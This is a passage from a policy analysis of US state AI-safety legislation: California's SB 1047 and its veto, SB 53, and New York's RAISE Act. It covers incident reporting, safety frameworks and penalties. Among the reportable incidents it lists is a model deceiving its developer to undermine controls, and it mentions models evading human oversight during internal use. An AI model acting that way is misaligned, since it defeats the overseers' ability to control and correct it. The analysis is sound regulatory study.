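a16z's argument that the bill would soon cover more models was weaker. The firm counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number to triple within a year. But the bill applied that threshold to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. For models trained from scratch, the threshold was 10^26 operations, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it. If training costs fell, the bill's $100 million test would also have excluded models that cost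 less than that to train.

The angriest exchange was over whether developers could go to prison. Y Combinator's letter warned that they "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", because perjury means knowingly making a false statement, which an honest but mistaken prediction is not. a16z largely accepted this account of perjury, but replied that executives would be swearing to predictions and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. Statements written that way would give the state little useful information. The amendments removed the perjury penalty, but developers would still have had to send the state a signed risk assessment, so they would still have had an incentive to pad it.

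### Open-weight models

Many start-ups build on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they cannot afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which promote or distribute open software and models, wrote jointly to Wiener that they supported the aim of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. Lofgren (2024) predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. She also thought nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

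Lofgren's second objection misread the bill. Wiener (2024) explained in his August 11 reply that the shutdown duty did not extend to downloaded copies of a model. Developers can already switch off models that they run on their own servers.

Her first objection was stronger. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care against unsafe modifications, but once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. A company such as Meta would have had to show before each release that even a modified version posed no unreasonable risk. That would have been easy for a weak model, but it might have been impossible for one that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, in which case the company would have had to keep the weights private. Supporters would call that the purpose of the bill, so the disagreement was about whether such models were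 close enough to justify the caution.

After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat, added that somebody in another state could still publish a dangerous model for Californians to download (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). Wiener generally answered such arguments by saying that the law would apply to any developer doing business in California. That would have covered a large American company, but not a foreign laboratory that published its model weights and did no business in the state.

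### Responsibility for other people's misuse

The California Chamber of Commerce complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". The final text of SB 1047 set a standard of reasonable care, so it did not impose liability regardless of culpability.

Both sides nevertheless described developers' liability inaccurately. Wiener wrote on July 1 that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". But the draft at that time allowed large penalties before any harm occurred, as Anthropic complained three weeks later. The August amendments made his description more accurate.

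Wiener and a16z also disagreed about how much of this liability was new. Wiener noted that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary tort law. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That limit would have mattered little in the disasters the bill was about, since most victims would have had no contract with the developer and many would have had physical injuries. But a16z was right that state penalties tied to the cost of training went beyond existing law.

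The underlying question was whether a developer is responsible when a criminal misuses its product. Anthropic compared AI models with laptops. Nobody blames a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses one of its machines to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. AI developers can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought they should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals with further training.

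### Sacramento or Washington

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 mainly on the grounds that frontier AI is a matter for the federal government. It argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security problem and that federal agencies have expertise that states would have to compete for. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing safety frameworks but did not say what was wrong with the frameworks. Wiener had also pointed out to Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended government licensing of advanced models to the US Senate in 2023, which would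 have been more intrusive than SB 1047.

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but they believed that Congress should set the rules for AI safety. They also believed that controlling the physical materials for weapons would do more good than controlling models. Wiener answered that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

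Wiener replied that relocating to Texas would not help a company that still did business in California. a16z found no such condition in the bill's text, and argued both that companies could escape the bill by leaving California and that it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. These arguments are hard to combine, because the more easily companies outside California could ignore the law, the less it would have burdened them.

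### Hypothetical harms and immature tests

NetChoice called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently. Even if that were true, it would not answer the concern about misuse, because a model could help someone build a weapon without learning anything independently. Lofgren objected more carefully that there was little evidence that models had contributed to mass casualties, and plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Wiener replied that separate bills dealt with those problems, and quoted the biologist Kevin Esvelt's expectation that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would have had to pay for compliance whether or not the dangers were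 real.

Lofgren also objected that the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren wrote that companies would have to adhere to guidance that nobody had written, which overstated the problem because the bill only required them to consider it. Wiener noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had already published draft guidance, and warned that waiting for complete standards would mean never legislating.

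The opponents' best argument was probably that there was no agreed science of testing, but it applied to only part of the bill. A company can publish its framework and report incidents without such a science. It would have been much harder for a court to decide whether a model posed an unreasonable risk when nobody agreed on how to measure it.

### The votes and the polls

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28. The Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9, so opposition there had grown since May even though the bill had become weaker. Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 27 in the 40-seat Senate. The Senate vote had met that threshold, but the Assembly vote had fallen six short.

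Both sides commissioned polls, with very different results.

| Who paid for the poll | How the question described the bill | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation (late August) | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a company did not take appropriate precautions | About 70% |
| Center for AI Safety | Tests before release, and safeguards if a model could help cause disasters such as a power grid shutdown | 77% |
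| Economic Security Project | Much the same description | 78% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency, heavy fines for small start-ups, and companies leaving California | 28% |

In the Chamber's poll, 46% were opposed and the rest were neutral. Its question mentioned no danger the bill might prevent and was wrong about small start-ups. The other three questions mentioned no costs. Few voters can have known the bill in detail, so these polls mainly measured reactions to the descriptions. They do suggest that most people liked the idea of compulsory safety tests when they heard no argument against it.

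### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, but he did not adopt most of the industry's arguments in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He did not mention start-ups, open-weight models or liability for misuse, and he expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, which contradicted OpenAI's main argument.

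Governor Newsom first objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of "actual risks". The thresholds were crude, but they only determined which developers had to assess the actual risks of their models. A law without any size threshold would have required either far more companies or government officials to assess risks.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". These distinctions make sense for medical or hiring tools but are less useful against catastrophic misuse, because someone seeking help with a pathogen could use the same general chatbot that answers customers' delivery questions. thezvi argued that a developer has little control over how a capable model is used after release, and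 none if the weights are public, so rules about particular uses would come too late.

Newsom also warned that a law aimed only at large models might give the public a "false sense of security", since small specialised models could be as dangerous. This could happen, but it is a reason to cover more models or describe the law modestly. It justifies a veto only if false confidence would do more harm than the safeguards would prevent, which Newsom did not try to show.

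Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he mentioned work at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. These positions are compatible if evidence can come from tests, near misses and trends in capability. But Newsom did not explain how much of this evidence would be enough, or why a bill that required developers to test their models and keep records would not help produce it.

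### Explaining the veto

Hardly anyone believed that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. thezvi thought he had vetoed SB 1047 instead because of worry about innovation, pressure from industry, his presidential ambitions, or some combination of these. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, attributed the veto to lobbyists. The policy writer Dean Ball was one of the few people to take Newsom even partly at his word.

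Some evidence suggests that Newsom sincerely wanted AI regulation. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto, he promised to work with the legislature on another bill, and he signed SB 53 a year later. None of this shows that he found SB 1047 too narrow. Weeks before the veto, he warned of its "chilling effect", a complaint that the bill would do too much. In August, his spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that he would judge the bill "on its merits". If its coverage was the problem, he could have asked Wiener to widen it while the legislature was still amending it.

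Some of the best evidence that persuasion mattered comes from Newsom himself, who said in an interview that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. His veto message and Lofgren's August letter to Wiener both contain the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and both stress that rules need an empirical basis. The congressional Democrats' arguments had probably reached his office, although a shared phrase cannot show how much they influenced him.

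The claim that Newsom vetoed the bill out of political ambition is mostly conjecture. Technology investors and senior Democrats wanted a veto, and a presidential candidate would want their goodwill. But most polls showed support for the bill, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry, including prominent Democrats, had asked him to sign it. A politician thinking only of his career could have found reasons to sign or veto it.

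Concern about innovation seems the most likely motive for the governor's veto. It fits his earlier warning and his remark in September that he wanted rules that support "risk-taking, but not recklessness". Lobbyists had spent the summer pressing the same concern on him, so the veto may reflect both sincere belief and successful lobbying.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li would help lead the state's work on new safeguards, with Tino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. thezvi saw the choice of Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as a sign that a16z had won Newsom over.

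## California's SB 53: disclosure instead of mandates

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, the experts Newsom chose on the day of the veto, published a draft report in March 2025. They received more than 60 responses and released the final version that June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no side on any bill. It advised legislators to "trust but verify" by drawing on what developers know about their own models while making sure that outsiders can check it. Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which had until then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

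### Evidence before the harm

Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 1047's opponents had called the harms it targeted theoretical. Bommasani and colleagues replied that legislators need not wait for a harm to happen, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, but wanted legislators to concentrate on the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine.

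The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that evidence of risks from frontier models had grown since the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and in April 2025 the company wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from documents that the developers had chosen to publish. If they had stopped publishing, California would have had no reliable way to get the same information.

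### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy

The group used the early internet to argue for acting soon. The internet's designers had built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, but it spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as businesses came to depend on the network. This is a good argument for early action, but it does not show which action to take, and a bad rule can also become entrenched.

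Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to make the science look uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' documents, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The group saw this history as a reason to make companies disclose what they know. But the 1966 warning was also a disclosure rule, and it failed partly because the industry had lobbied to keep it short.

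Energy companies had similar private knowledge. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000, and ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy. In public, the industry stressed the uncertainty about global warming. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that independent experts should be able to check a company's account of its own risks.

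The group acknowledged that AI companies may have different motives from tobacco and oil companies, and some commenters on the draft pointed out that AI developers already publish safety reports. Another difference is that the tobacco and oil companies hid what they knew, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Requiring disclosure cannot reveal what nobody knows, so the group also wanted outsiders to test models.

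The group's three examples of successful regulation were building codes, seat belts and pesticide rules, all of which are largely prescriptive. California's building code sets the maximum height of a stair, and federal law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. So the report's history does not support disclosure over mandates in general. The better argument for starting with disclosure is that the science of testing AI models is still immature, whereas engineers already know how to build a safe staircase.

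### The group's recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose where they get their training data, how they manage risks and protect their models from theft, what they find in tests before release, and how people use the models afterwards. They cited a 2024 index of major developers' openness, in which the average score was 31% for efforts to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models in use. They also took seriously the risk of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot and change nothing, and advised the state to plan in advance how it would use the information.

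The group noted that many developers' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. It suggested a safe harbor, a legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in 2024. The group also wanted a system for sharing testers' findings, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

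Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Breaking a voluntary promise was usually legal, so an employee who reported that a company had released a model in violation of its own safety framework might have had no protection. The group suggested that legislators consider covering such cases, and perhaps contractors as well.

The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It recommended a short list of reportable events at first, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones. Agencies could then be given the power to expand the list. The group warned that companies in other industries often fail to report even when the law requires it.

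### Two classes of developer

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the signed text, which places some duties on every frontier developer and more on large ones. The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers counts affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid it by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

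| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it and follow it |
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send regular summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them | Report them |
| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk | Also banned on compliance with the framework |
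| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gag clauses | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Smaller developers have several duties but, as the last row shows, face no fine for breaking them. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a developer of either size.

### What large developers must publish

A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its response to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change,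 publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, so a developer that breaks a safety commitment in its framework now violates state law. But the law sets almost no minimum standards for those commitments. For example, a developer must explain its approach to outside evaluation, but it could probably comply by saying it seldom uses any.

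Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers details such as the model's languages, intended uses and release date. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can include this in a system card, a document that many developers already publish with a new model. It can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

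A model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if it evades controls while doing research inside the company. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

### Incidents, false statements and whistleblowers

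SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

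A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first three definitions require actual harm, so developers do not have to report the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone. The public can also submit reports. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary, but individual reports are exempt from public records requests.

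SB 53's ban on false statements is its most direct response to the tobacco and energy cases. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but a company that makes reassuring statements while concealing alarming test results could be fined.

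The new whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or federal authorities, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees depend on California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also helps them, because a large developer that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law, so any employee who reports this is protected. This closes much of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified.

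Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation. The penalty can apply even if nobody was harmed, whereas the large fines under SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not expressly let the Attorney General demand the unredacted framework or ask a court to stop a release.

The law also blocks cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. For incident reporting, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

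### What the law left out

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting "key elements" of the expert report. This is fair, but the elements it omits mostly concern verification. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation of models, protect independent researchers who test them, or require developers to report how people use their models. Its new whistleblower rules do not cover contractors, and no agency can add to the list of reportable incidents.

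The legislature also rejected some of the group's advice by using both company size and training computation to decide which companies SB 53 covers. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models, and favored using training computation only as a first filter.

### From the July bill to the signed law

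SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, sets out amendments that Wiener had accepted. The most important required an annual compliance audit by an independent firm. The committee's staff compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The audits would start in 2030 to give a market for AI auditors time to develop.

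The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its safety framework. It would also have identified any part of the framework too unclear to check. Identifying unclear parts would have been a modest remedy for vague promises, and the signed law has no similar requirement. Neither task involved testing a model, so even the July bill would not have required the outside evaluation that the expert group had emphasized.

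Amendments on September 5 removed the audits. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for September 11, attributes this and the other cuts to "opposition concerns" without naming who asked for each. The trade groups' letters in the two analyses provide some of that information. CalChamber wrote the main letters, with allies including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

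| Change after July | What the published letters show |
|---|---|
| No outside audits | No request: the July letters addressed a draft without audits, and the September letter a draft that had dropped them |
| Attorney General can no longer redefine which developers the law covers | CalChamber and its allies objected to this power |
| Summaries and system cards replace more detailed disclosures | CalChamber and its allies asked for this |
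| Public information and lawful federal activity no longer count toward catastrophic risk | CalChamber and its allies asked for such exclusions |
| Cyberattacks count only if a model acts without meaningful human oversight | CalChamber and its allies objected to covering mere assistance |
| Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | CalChamber and its allies wanted more, namely proof of intent |
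| Contractors lose protection | CalChamber and its allies objected to calling them employees, but suggested another way to cover them |
| Revenue threshold rises from $100 million to $500 million | No request: CalChamber and its allies opposed using company size at all |

The legislature went further on contractors than the trade groups had publicly asked, so outside testers, who might be the first to notice a problem, lost the new protection.

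Some less noticeable cuts to the bill also reduced what the public and the state would learn. The July version would have required developers to explain why they decided to release each model and what limits they had placed on outside testers. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use and tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds, which could have alerted the state before anyone was hurt.

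The committee described the change in penalties as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but the July version's $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A knowing violation without such a risk carried at most $100,000, and an unknowing one $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first offense. The signed law has a single limit of $1 million and no grace period. A company that deliberately published a misleading report that endangered nobody could therefore face a larger fine under the signed law than under the July version.

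The Senate had passed its original, narrower version 37 to 0. It approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Who supported it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only qualified approval. In its letter, which the September committee analysis reproduces, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also warned that competition could push developers to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs, and argued that a common legal duty would prevent this.

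The endorsement is unsurprising, since the signed law is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for most incident reports. Anthropic also acknowledged that it already did most of what the bill required, so compliance would cost it little. That does not make its argument about competition wrong, since a company that already pays for safety work has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

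Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters and opponents in September. OpenAI, Meta and Google were not on the list in July or September. Anthropic noted in its letter that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety practices similar to its own, so they may have had less to fear from this bill than from SB 1047.

Among the trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended further. The Chamber of Progress criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July text of SB 53.

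CalChamber and its allies made a better case. They argued that the law should cover models according to their risk, not their developer's size, and they could quote the expert report in support. The argument was awkward for CalChamber, which had warned voters a year earlier that SB 1047 would impose heavy fines on small start-ups. The groups also feared that hackers might steal the confidential summaries from the state, which is reasonable because the summaries may describe weaknesses in unreleased models. Their complaint that a paperwork error could cost $1 million is less convincing, because the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation. But the legislature refused their request for 60 days to correct mistakes, and it did not add a clause they wanted stating that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified.

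Wiener presented the bill as proof that "safety does not stifle success". It gave him much less than he had wanted in 2024, but this time Governor Newsom signed. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold, so his decision to sign it casts doubt on that complaint.

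### How much a self-written standard can achieve

Supporters of disclosure can argue that detailed mandates could quickly become outdated. Between the veto and the expert report, developers began to improve models substantially by letting them compute for longer before answering. A statute with detailed tests for 2024 models might already have needed revision. Under SB 53, a developer can update its framework as it learns more, and legislators can compare frameworks before deciding whether to make any practice compulsory.

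The duty to comply also gives existing promises legal force. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, but skips the test to release a model before a rival. Before 2026, this might have caused embarrassment. It is now a violation punishable by a fine, and an employee who reports it has legal protection. Falsely claiming to have run the test is a second violation. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so an injured person might cite the broken promise as evidence of negligence.

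The same developer could avoid most of this by removing the test from its framework, releasing the model, and publishing the new framework with a justification. The law seems to allow up to 30 days to publish, so the public might learn of the change only after the release. A poor justification would attract criticism from journalists and researchers, but the Attorney General has no clear power to reject it. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the weaker framework still amounted to reasonable care. In SB 53, the legislature merely says in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

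The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A developer with $10 billion in revenue earns that much in less than an hour, so delaying an important model by a day could easily cost more than the fine. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the statute does not explain how to count them. The publicity of a state lawsuit probably deters a large company more than the fine does.

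That deterrent works only if somebody discovers the violation. Without auditors, the Attorney General has to rely mainly on employees and on inconsistencies between published documents. An employee can fairly easily tell that the company skipped a promised test, but proving that it ran the test badly or interpreted a vague commitment in its own favor is much harder. Removing the audits was therefore probably the most damaging of the September cuts.

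Relying on disclosure also carries a constitutional risk. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A release date meets that description, but an assessment of catastrophic risk involves a good deal of judgment. A developer that objected to publishing one might therefore have a plausible challenge to some of the law's most useful requirements.

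## New York's RAISE Act and the governor's rewriting of it

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul had not yet decided on it. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, which went through three main versions. Bores introduced the first, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on March 5, 2025. Both chambers passed a heavily amended version, a later New York State Assembly print, on June 12. Hochul signed that version on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. She signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

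| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compliance audit | Every year | None | None |
| Who bears the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Much the same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
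| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of event |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |

### What the legislature removed before it voted

Legislators made some of the largest cuts before the bill reached Hochul. The March version resembled SB 1047. It required an annual outside audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. These provisions were gone by June 9, when the Senate last amended the bill, according to the legislative database Open States.

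A less noticeable change concerned the safety framework. The March text required it to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The June text required only that it "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the act, which would have made a vague framework harder to challenge.

Legislators also narrowed the bill's treatment of misuse. Under the March version, a harm that someone else inflicted counted against the developer if its activities had made that harm substantially easier or more likely. Under the June version, such a harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

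Trade groups had complained about this part of the bill in a May 2025 letter, which appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They objected to an "unmanageable liability standard" for misuse by third parties and argued that rigid duties before release did not suit a technology that improves through rapid testing. The June wording partly met the first complaint, although the letter does not show who proposed that wording. The liability complaint was somewhat overstated, because the bill let the attorney general seek penalties for breaches of its safety duties but did not make developers compensate victims of misuse.

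The maximum fines for the biggest developers had already fallen between the March and June versions, before the final law reduced them further. The June maximums of $10 million and $30 million were lower than the March percentages for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March version, $10 million under the June version and $1 million under the final law.

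### The ban on dangerous releases

The wording of the ban did not change between March and June. It covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could have sought the full fine or a court order even if no one had been harmed. SB 1047 had reserved its large fines for actual harm or an imminent threat, so New York's legislature passed the stricter bill in this respect.

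The bill's test was whether deploying a model "would create" an unreasonable risk, so the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that it would. Commentators disagreed about who would have judged the risk, and the text supports neither of the following readings. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described a ban on models that "the developer determines" to be too dangerous. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" over what counted as unreasonable.

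It might have been difficult to persuade a judge in the case that most worried the bill's supporters. Suppose a model gives its users a 1% chance of carrying out a biological attack. Many people would call that risk unreasonable, but the developer could answer that an attack was not a probable consequence of releasing the model. The June wording on misuse had therefore weakened the ban before Hochul removed it. The ban would have been easier to apply to a model that committed serious crimes without meaningful human intervention, because the extra tests covered only harm that another person inflicted.

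S. 8828 removed the ban by repealing the whole article that Hochul had signed and replacing it with a new one. The new article also dropped the duties to install appropriate safeguards and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The June version had required the protections in the safety framework to be reasonable and, if they worked, to reduce the risk "appropriately". The final act requires the framework to cover ten topics, as in California, but sets no similar minimum standard for its quality.

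### Who is covered, and what they must report

The change from computing costs to revenue changes which companies have the heaviest duties. The June version would have applied in full to a start-up that has spent $300 million training frontier models but earns $50 million a year. Under the final act, the start-up must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework, and the attorney general can fine only large frontier developers. Unlike the cost thresholds in the June version and SB 1047, the revenue test will keep established companies' new models covered as computing gets cheaper.

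New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, but adopted nearly all of California's definition of an incident. The June version required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or a serious failure of their controls, if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final act, as under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. The list of reportable events probably matters more for early warning than the deadline does.

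In other respects the amendment made the bill stricter, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. Developers must now publish a transparency report with each new model, which the June version did not require. The amendment lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to just over 50 and dropped the "probable consequence" test. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The June version banned only knowingly false or misleading statements and omissions in or about the documents that a company produced under the act. The final version bans any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

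### What New York added to California's model

New York's main addition is a regulator. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state, and makes large frontier developers pay the office's costs. The office receives incident reports and can write binding rules. It can also consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including what they learn after an incident. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

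The office could use these powers to reverse some of the amendment's cuts. It could probably require large developers to report thefts of model weights that have not hurt anyone, or to send it their safety frameworks. The clause would be much harder to read as permission to ban a release or order an audit, since all its examples concern information. The Reason Foundation had complained that the original bill moved decisions about AI safety from the legislature to executive agencies. That objection arguably applies more to the final act, which gives an agency a rule-making power that the June version lacked.

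Large frontier developers must also register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. To register, they file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts, which they must renew at least every two years. A company that fails to register faces a penalty, after a hearing, of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company of this size. The final act still bars some companies from operating a model, but only for missing paperwork or unpaid fees. The office must publish a list of registered companies, so the public will learn which ones accept that the law covers them.

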